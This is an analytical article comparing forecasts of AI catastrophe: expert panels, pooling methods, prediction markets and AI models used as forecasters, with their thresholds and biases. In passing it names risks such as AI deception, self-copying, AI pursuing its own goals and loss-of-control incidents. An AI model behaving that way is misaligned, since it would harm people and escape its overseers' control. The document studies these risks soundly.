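| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that the whole group is wrong.

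With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The risk of AI pursuing its own goals fell by eight percentage points to 9%. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. The largest falls were among the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that higher estimates had more room to fall. The study's data can't show which of these explanations is right.

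Both columns are conditional forecasts, and the study gives no probability for either scenario. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, not 21.5%. The mitigation scenario is also vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept its description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

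### What counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study

The study's definition of catastrophic harm does not require a systemic incident, so cumulative losses can also qualify. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, one panellist called the severity question "severely flawed" because it counted harm even where AI was beneficial overall. The panellist imagined 200 graphic designers, each losing a year's income of $50,000. Their combined loss of $10 million is already "substantial" on the scale. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, enough for the top level, even if everyone else gained more than those workers lost. This may partly explain why the estimates for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10%.

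Another panellist asked whether harm should mean all the damage AI does or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients and delays their transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that those patients could not get, the extra harm from the formula may be much smaller than its total harm. Experts who answered this question differently would have given different ratings even if they agreed about the facts.

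The headline figures also leave out many systemic incidents. An AI failure that stopped payments across one country and cost $5 billion, for example, would count as "severe". The listed risk closest to systemic failure is "multi-agent risks", whose definition includes cascading failures among AI systems. It was not among the five risks with the highest average severity.

The financial scale has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Six experts who tested the questions beforehand thought the original threshold for "catastrophic", $10 billion, was too low, because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The team raised it to $100 billion but did not extend the level below. The levels may also be uneven across kinds of harm. A permanent authoritarian takeover has the same rating as a $100 billion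 loss, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters whose accuracy had been measured. Of the 826 people invited, either directly or after a colleague nominated them, 163 took part, and the most worried may have been the most willing. Each also rated their own field, where concern may be greatest. Four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Some risks also had few experts, with only 34 people claiming expertise in environmental harm.

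All 272 experts also chose, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then power centralisation with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. No risk was chosen by a majority. These choices partly support the severity ranking, but overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

The panel also rated who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. It judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, the developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible, and information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. The experts agreed much more on these questions than on the chance of catastrophe, where they differed sharply. For example, some thought the risk of AI pursuing its own goals was implausible with current systems, while others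 thought harm could come very quickly if it came at all.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". But the study's estimates may be too imprecise to compare with such a threshold. The paper describes them as averages of expert belief, uses 10% only as a reference level, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that level. The study is better evidence of which risks experts take most seriously than of how likely any of them is to cause a catastrophe.

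### Why the 18 figures do not give a total

Eighteen separate chances of more than 10% look as if they must add up to near certainty. If each were exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Putting in the five higher figures from the table raises this to about 91%. But if the risks overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the total would be 21.5%. That is the minimum, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the chance of the most likely one.

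The risks overlap. If someone designed a pathogen with a model's help, the deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a race between companies had led one of them to release the model too early, the deaths could also count under competitive dynamics. One event would then appear in three of the 18 figures.

Risks that involve different events may still have a common cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that safeguards fail badly, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of becoming catastrophic. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 44%, roughly half what it would be if the risks were independent.

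Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that their 18 figures don't imply that this probability is high, since the outcomes are probably correlated. It can't be calculated from the published averages, which also come from a different group of experts for each risk, so researchers who want it would have to ask experts for it directly.

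### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends the same people a new survey about once a month, so that changes in the results reflect changes of mind and not only a change of participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute set it up. The first three surveys, or waves, included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

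Unlike the Delphi team, LEAP's organisers weighted experts' answers to make the results more representative of the people they had set out to reach. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk, made up 14% of those the organisers first targeted but 28% of those who responded. Giving them less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results, which is some reassurance about this kind of self-selection. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, however. LEAP also uses proper scoring rules to reward accuracy.

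Asking the same people again reveals small shifts in their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart about AI's impact on society by 2040. Participants used a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants changed their answers by one point or less.

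Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

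Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the event would come by 2035, assuming it happened at all, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. If the 25% rests on the same assumption, multiplying it by each group's probability that the event happens at all gives an overall chance by 2031 of about 16% for the experts (0.62 × 0.25) and 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other.

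The experts' answers imply a 31% chance by 2035. A constant hazard rate of about 4% a year would produce almost exactly that figure and the 62% by 2050. The medians therefore imply that the yearly risk will hardly grow, even though the same panel expects the use of AI to increase several times over. The experts may be assuming that safeguards will improve at a similar pace, or they may not have checked their two answers against each other.

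Forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, as sources of harm. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The first two could spread harm through shared systems, so this question comes closest of any in either study to a systemic incident. However, its threshold depends on the size of the harm, and a single plane crash could meet it.

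### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, the forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, again defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

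| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold. One possible reason for the difference is that the scenarios fix the pace of progress only until 2030, so a world that starts slowly still has decades afterwards to develop the same dangerous systems. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the 0.08% median, which is 1 in 1,250, and people find it hard to tell such small chances apart. If that median had been 0.2%, the increase would have been fivefold in every column.

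Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute then calculated the share of each expert's total risk that was due to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share thought other dangers remain serious by themselves.

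To get a single figure for 2030, a forecaster would need to assign a probability to each scenario. With a 10% chance of rapid progress and a 90% chance of slow progress, the risk would be about 0.17%. If the two were equally likely, it would be 0.54%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the weights, although this calculation leaves out the moderate scenario that LEAP has used elsewhere.

LEAP's first wave seemed to supply those weights, but the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute initially reported their answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* compares this to reading a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance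 of winning. The mistake is easy to make, because both quantities are percentages and both sets of answers add up to 100. The institute corrected its report and its announcement of the panel.

The critique also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress and might have raised people's expectations. Events have since weakened that objection, at least for research. In the scenario's original wording, AI systems would rarely find new and workable solutions to difficult problems by the end of 2030. In those first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. A forecaster who relies on the 0.08% figure today is assuming slow progress that AI has already exceeded in mathematics, although the slow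 scenario may still describe household robots well.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

Wave 9 included three other questions on related harms and responses, including cybercrime and democracy. The median expert expected yearly cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Even under slow progress, losses would total more than $100 billion within four years, so estimates depend heavily on whether a question counts a single event or a running total. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, under rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by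 2040.

The last of these questions was whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already on the market. Without a written definition, forecasters could have interpreted it to fit their own predictions.

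### Pooling six answers into one

A panel's published figure also depends on how the organisers combine the answers, which is known as pooling. Six Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance of AI killing more than a million people in a single year of the next decade, and they gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%.

The arithmetic mean of the six forecasts is 17.3%. The median is 13%, halfway between the two middle answers, 10% and 16%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 10/90, or about 0.111. Multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root gives 0.108, which converts back to a probability of 9.7% (0.108/1.108).

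The table shows how each method responds when some of the answers become more extreme.

| Method | Actual answers | 1% becomes 0.01% | 35% and 40% become 80% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 4.8% | 19% |
| Median | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 17.2% | 33% |

The arithmetic mean is defensible if exactly one of the forecasters has the right probability and nobody knows which. If the mean is 17.3%, an insurer should then expect to pay out $17.30 on a $100 policy. Murphy and colleagues also use averages where the answers to a question must add up to 100%, because medians taken separately for each option may not. But the mean mostly reflects the high answers. If one forecaster lowers an estimate from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold drop, the mean hardly changes.

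The geometric mean of odds gives full weight to the confidence expressed by a very low answer. This makes sense if the forecasters are well calibrated and the answer reflects real knowledge. If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds also double, so the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 26.8% and pooling first gives 29.5%. But one careless answer can dominate the geometric mean. If one of the six forecasters enters 0%, the pooled estimate is 0%, whatever the other five believe.

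The median is the safest choice when some answers may be typing errors, misunderstandings or attempts to influence the result, because extreme answers have little effect on it. This is also true of extreme answers that reflect real alarm, so two of the six forecasters could become almost certain of disaster without changing the median.

The same problem can arise when one person's estimates vary. One of Samotsvety's forecasters reported swinging between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric average, which would be 2%. An ordinary average would give about 10%.

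All three methods obscure how widely the six answers are split, with two at 2% or below and two at 35% or above. They also obscure a disagreement about what the question covers. The 40% estimate included wars fought with AI, while in another comment a forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI should count. Pooling is meant to combine beliefs about the same event, and no formula can correct for answers about different events. The answers were also not fully independent, because at least one forecaster consulted published figures from Metaculus.

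Splits of this kind are also normal in larger panels. Across the LEAP questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows on its own.

The choice between mean and median also affects comparisons between panels. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, so the two could publish different figures from identical answers. The difference is largest when a minority gives much higher probabilities than the rest. If three-quarters of a panel gave 5% and the rest gave 71%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 21.5%, the same as the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities.

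## Forecasting platforms and AI forecasters

Anyone can register on a forecasting platform, pick a question and change their answer as news comes in, whereas the organisers of an expert panel choose who answers and when. The platforms Metaculus and Manifold have published some of the highest probabilities for an AI incident within a few years.

### How each site arrives at a probability

Metaculus users write the site's questions. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Eighty-four people entered probabilities. The site's headline figure, a median that gives recent answers more weight, ended at about 1%, and the question resolved No.

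Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and rankings, and with cash in some tournaments. Its basic score for a yes-or-no question is logarithmic. A forecast of 5% earns 93 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 332 if it does. A forecast of 1% earns 99 or loses 564. Going from 5% to 1% gains six points if the event doesn't happen and loses another 232 if it does, so it raises the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the chance is below about 2.5%.

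Manifold is a prediction market where users buy and sell shares with a play currency called mana. A share that pays 100 mana if an event happens might cost 25. Someone who believes the event has a 40% chance would then expect to gain 15 mana by buying it. Each purchase raises the price, so that person will keep buying until the price reaches 40 or they run out of mana. The price serves as the probability estimate, and it gives most weight to the people who stake the most, who tend to have a record of winning or strong opinions.

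### The figures, with their dates

Metaculus has two questions on AI malfunctions before 2032. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the severity threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other sets it at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Both count only events in which an AI system behaved unexpectedly, which excludes deliberate misuse. Manifold has a market with the lower threshold and several smaller ones on narrower or deadlier events.

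| Site and event | Date of figure | Probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 100 deaths or $1 billion, before 2032 | January 2025 | 80% | 136 |
| The same | October 2025 | 80% | 141 |
| Metaculus: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, before 2032 | December 2024 | 25% | 37 |
| The same | October 2025 | 40% | 41 |
| Manifold: 100 deaths or $1 billion, by end of 2030 | October 2025 | 71% | 71 |
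| Manifold: loss of control costing over $100 million, in 2026 | May 2026 | 25% | 26 |
| Manifold: rogue AI kills a million people, by 2030 | February 2026 | 3% | 8 |
| Manifold: AI kills over 5% of humanity, before 2030 | March 2025 | 5% | 7 |

All of these figures predate the intrusions that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, so they may have changed a lot since.

The October 2025 figures for the lower threshold are closer than they look because they cover different periods. Metaculus' 80% covers a little over six years and Manifold's 71% a little over five. At a constant hazard rate, both come to roughly 0.25 a year, more than ten times the 2% in the outage example. The rate is higher partly because a single crash of an AI-piloted airliner would meet the threshold, so neither figure is a probability of a systemic incident.

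### Thin trading

The median probability on the Metaculus question with the higher threshold rose from 25% to 40% between December 2024 and October 2025, while the number of forecasters grew by four. The group was small, and the middle half of its answers in December ranged from 8% to 60%, so a few new forecasters, or a few existing ones changing their minds, could have moved the median that far.

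The two Metaculus forecasts are also odd when taken together. An 80% chance and a 40% chance correspond to total hazards of about 1.6 and 0.5 over the period, so an event ten times as deadly, or 200 times as costly, would be only about three times rarer. If severity follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.5 for deaths and 0.2 for financial cost, both low enough that the largest disasters would dominate the expected damage. The forecasters may believe this, but it is more likely that the mismatch arose because different groups answered the two questions, 141 people in one case and 41 in the other.

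Manifold's prices are similarly uneven. On 30 October 2025, they put the chance of an incident at 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027, 54% by the end of 2028, 62% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. These prices imply that, if no incident has happened before the year begins, the chance of one is 27% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 17% in 2029 and 24% in 2030. There is no obvious reason for the risk to drop for two years and then rise.

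*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argued that the prices of shares and other existing financial instruments reflect too many other factors to measure AI risk well, and offered a series of Manifold markets on AI disasters of increasing size. Together, their prices were meant to form a curve similar to a bond yield curve. In early 2025 the markets put the probability of at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and of at least 1,000 deaths at 55%, which is inconsistent because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. In a large market, someone would have corrected the mistake by buying the second and selling the first for a risk-free profit, but these markets had fewer than 15 traders each and used play money.

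### Waiting years for a payout

Questions that take years to resolve discourage traders from betting, even when they are sure that a price is wrong. Suppose a market prices an AI disaster within five years at 10%, and a trader believes the probability is 5%. A bet against the disaster costs 90 mana and pays 100 if no disaster happens, so the expected payout is 95, a gain of 5.6% over five years, or 1.1% a year. The trader could bet the same mana on next month's election instead, so the price may stay at 10%. Metaculus users stake nothing, so a long forecast doesn't tie up currency they could bet elsewhere, though they too wait years for their points.

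### Disputes about what happened

Traders also have to predict how a judge will interpret the question. In the comments on Manifold's $1 billion market, one user suggested that the CrowdStrike outage might already qualify if ChatGPT or a similar tool had written the faulty code. The market's creator was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. Another user wrote that a qualifying incident had already happened.

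The creator plans to cancel the bets for any year whose only incidents are borderline. When a trader objected that this would wipe out legitimate profits, the creator suggested settling those bets at 50% instead. The choice affects today's price. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a clear incident, a 20% chance of a borderline one and a 60% chance of neither. The fair price is 25% (20/80) if borderline years are cancelled and 30% if they settle at 50%. Both are higher than the 20% chance of a clear incident, which is the figure a reader would want to know.

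Small differences in market rules can determine which kinds of harm count. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has an AI-written description that counts economic harm from market disruptions, which the $1 billion market generally leaves out. It excludes harm from AI operating as designed, and therefore systemic incidents in which every system works as intended but their interaction causes harm. A clarification to Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*, which runs to 2035, lets deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars accumulate towards the total even if the cars are safer than human drivers, so the market could resolve Yes because of a technology that saved lives.

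### Bets that nobody could collect

Prediction markets can understate the risk of a catastrophe because traders gain nothing from a correct bet if civilisation ends. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and Manifold would survive to pay out in one catastrophe out of five. Traders can ignore the other four, since their winnings would be worthless. That leaves a 2% chance of being paid for Yes and a 90% chance of being paid for No, so the fair price of Yes is 2/92, or about 2%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, arguing that in most futures where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the market covers only the unlikely remainder in which bets still settle.

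This objection has little force against smaller events. A user commenting on a Manifold market about a billion deaths doubted that many people expected the site to outlast such an event, and proposed a market on a sudden disaster with 100 or more deaths instead. The $1 billion questions also concern smaller events. If an AI failure froze payments at forty banks, Manifold could still settle the bets, perhaps a few days late. Thin trading, slow payouts and vague rules are therefore more serious weaknesses for systemic incidents. They also make it hard to interpret the 3% in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1*, which is lower than the 5% for several hundred million deaths. The lower figure excludes deliberate misuse and is eleven months newer, but one market had eight traders and the other seven, so the difference may not be meaningful.

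### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AI models can answer hundreds of such questions without a reward. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes the forecasts of four leading language models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute picks the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and takes only one from each model family.

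In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each AI model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute publishes the unweighted median and repeats the exercise every week. The table shows the forecasts of 10 September 2026 for a global catastrophe. The second column covers only catastrophes whose proximate cause is AI. The last column gives the yearly rate of AI-caused catastrophe that the forecasts imply for the period between the previous row's date and the current row's date.

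| Horizon | Caused by AI | Any cause | Implied yearly rate, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

The 0.14% in the second row is the remaining 0.46 percentage points divided by the 3.3 years between September 2027 and the end of 2030. On these figures, the yearly risk is about fourteen times higher after the first year than during it.

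That calculation assumes a constant rate within each period. It also treats the medians as one forecaster's opinion, although the median at each horizon may come from a different pair of models. The "0.01%" may also be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 28. If the risk instead grew smoothly, it would have to almost triple every year and reach about 0.5% a year by the end of 2030, well above the average for the two decades that follow. So either the forecasts reflect a sharp change after 2027, such as the arrival of much more capable AI, or the models just tend to give very small numbers for short periods. The published medians are consistent with both explanations.

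The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so both of those must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 is therefore well below the other three, which are fairly close together. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2% by 2050 on a similar question.

AIRO also covers smaller harms that more closely resemble a systemic incident, including cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, in which AI causes harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The forecasts are for cumulative harm, however, so many separate attacks could together reach a threshold without any single failure spreading. Each threshold can also be met in several ways. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which values a death at $2.2 million, compared with $10 million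 in Manifold's market. Financial losses therefore reach AIRO's threshold much sooner than they would at Manifold's rate, and a reader who takes the results as forecasts of deaths alone will greatly overestimate the risk of that many deaths.

To test how faster progress affects the risk, the institute asks each model to forecast the best score on the capabilities index in six months, then to assume that the score reaches the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under this assumption, the forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The expert panel's figures rose more than twelvefold between slow and rapid progress, but those scenarios describe very different worlds in 2030, whereas six months of faster-than-expected progress is a much smaller change.

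There is some reason to doubt the 1.42. The writer Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute still rated the models below the top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they expected gradual improvement.

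### Parity on ForecastBench

The case for taking AIRO seriously rests largely on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and the other half from prediction sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still outperformed the best model. They noted that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up.

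In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites.

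A result of this kind fails to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The human forecasts also date from July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the superforecasters never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, so ForecastBench compares AI with less than the best people can do.

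Results from other contests are consistent with the institute's. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by a wide margin on Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these bots, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete. By late 2026, the best AI systems were at least level with top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

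### From ordinary questions to rare events

De Neufville attributes the bots' success mostly to using base rates and researching thoroughly. In half an hour, a model can do work that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can also look up what happened in earlier cases when a person might rely on judgement to save time.

That advantage shrinks when there are hardly any earlier cases. A model can find every cloud outage since 2010 faster than any human analyst, but its estimate of the share of future outages that AI will cause is still a guess. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters say that AI does well where data are plentiful and poorly where data are sparse and context-dependent. ForecastBench is also a weak test of accuracy on very small probabilities, because its scoring barely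 separates a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1% when the event doesn't happen.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single 5% event that happened. If AIRO's models make the same error, their figures for 2030 are probably too low, because faster progress means more risk in the models' own forecasts.

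AI forecasters can still help estimate the probability of a systemic incident, because several steps in a causal model are the ordinary short-range questions they are skilled at, such as how many banks will depend on one supplier next year or how quickly companies will patch a flaw. A human forecaster has more reason to trust an AI's answers to these questions than its answer to whether a tenth of humanity will die.

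### Whether AI forecasts are independent evidence

Agreement between an AI system and a human panel is informative only if they reached it separately. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much forecasters on ForecastBench add to information they already have. For questions from prediction sites, both models and superforecasters could see a recent market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

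The institute also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The comparison shows that much of a model's apparent skill can come from the price it is given. It doesn't show that the best systems merely copy the price, because the baseline models had less help than Cassi's system.

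In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The question set no deadline, and the models had no web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably repeat what people have written, including published polls.

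Adding more models does little to correct an error that they share. If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.9, which is only an illustration, four models are worth 1.08 forecasts and 241 models are worth 1.11. AIRO's four models come from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their errors may well be strongly correlated.

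Some of the evidence suggests that the models were not simply copying. AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times the expert panel's, so its models were not just repeating that panel. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That could reflect better reasoning about what AI can do, or different training. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models, which could mean that they were converging on the truth or that the models had been trained on more of the same material.

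Human forecasters also borrow figures. One of Samotsvety's forecasters consulted Metaculus figures that included the 25% for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which came from a few dozen people. A model that searches the web could find both the Metaculus page and the Samotsvety forecast and treat them as two independent sources. The institute could measure part of this effect by running AIRO's models again with published probabilities removed from their search results, although this would not remove the influence of any probabilities in the models' training data.

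## Putting the estimates on one scale: thresholds, wording and who is asked

The table lists the main estimates by the number of deaths an event must cause to count, lowest first. Three of them come from the following surveys. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in which, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of discussion. In 2023 a survey of AI researchers asked about human extinction. In February 2026 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a similar question. The last column gives each figure scaled to five years, assuming a constant hazard rate in every row but the first. A dash marks a horizon too long or too vague to scale.

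| Source and date | Event | Horizon | Respondents | Figure | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), June 2026 | AI-driven event: 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | Experts | Median, 62% | About 15% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI malfunction: 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | About 140 users | Weighted median, 80% | About 70% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | AI incident: 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71 traders | Price, 71% | About 70% |
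| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Dangerous capabilities: 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar intangible harm | End of 2030 | AI risk specialists | Mean, 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | AI kills over 1 million people in one year | Ten years | Six forecasters | Geometric mean of odds, 9.7% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), June 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2030 | Experts | Median, 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) | 0.1% or 1% |
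| Automated AI Risk Outlook, September 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | End of 2030 | Four AI models | Median, 0.47% | 0.5% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2030 | Superforecasters | Median, 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI | None | 1,321 researchers | Median, 5% | – |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 59 attendees | Median, 25% | – |

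In a single survey, LEAP's experts gave 62% on one question and 0.08% on another. The second question had a much higher severity threshold, a deadline 20 years earlier and an assumption of slow progress, which together lowered the answer by a factor of 775. Answers differed far less between groups of respondents. On the first question, superforecasters gave the highest answer, 70%, which was twice the lowest, the public's 35%.

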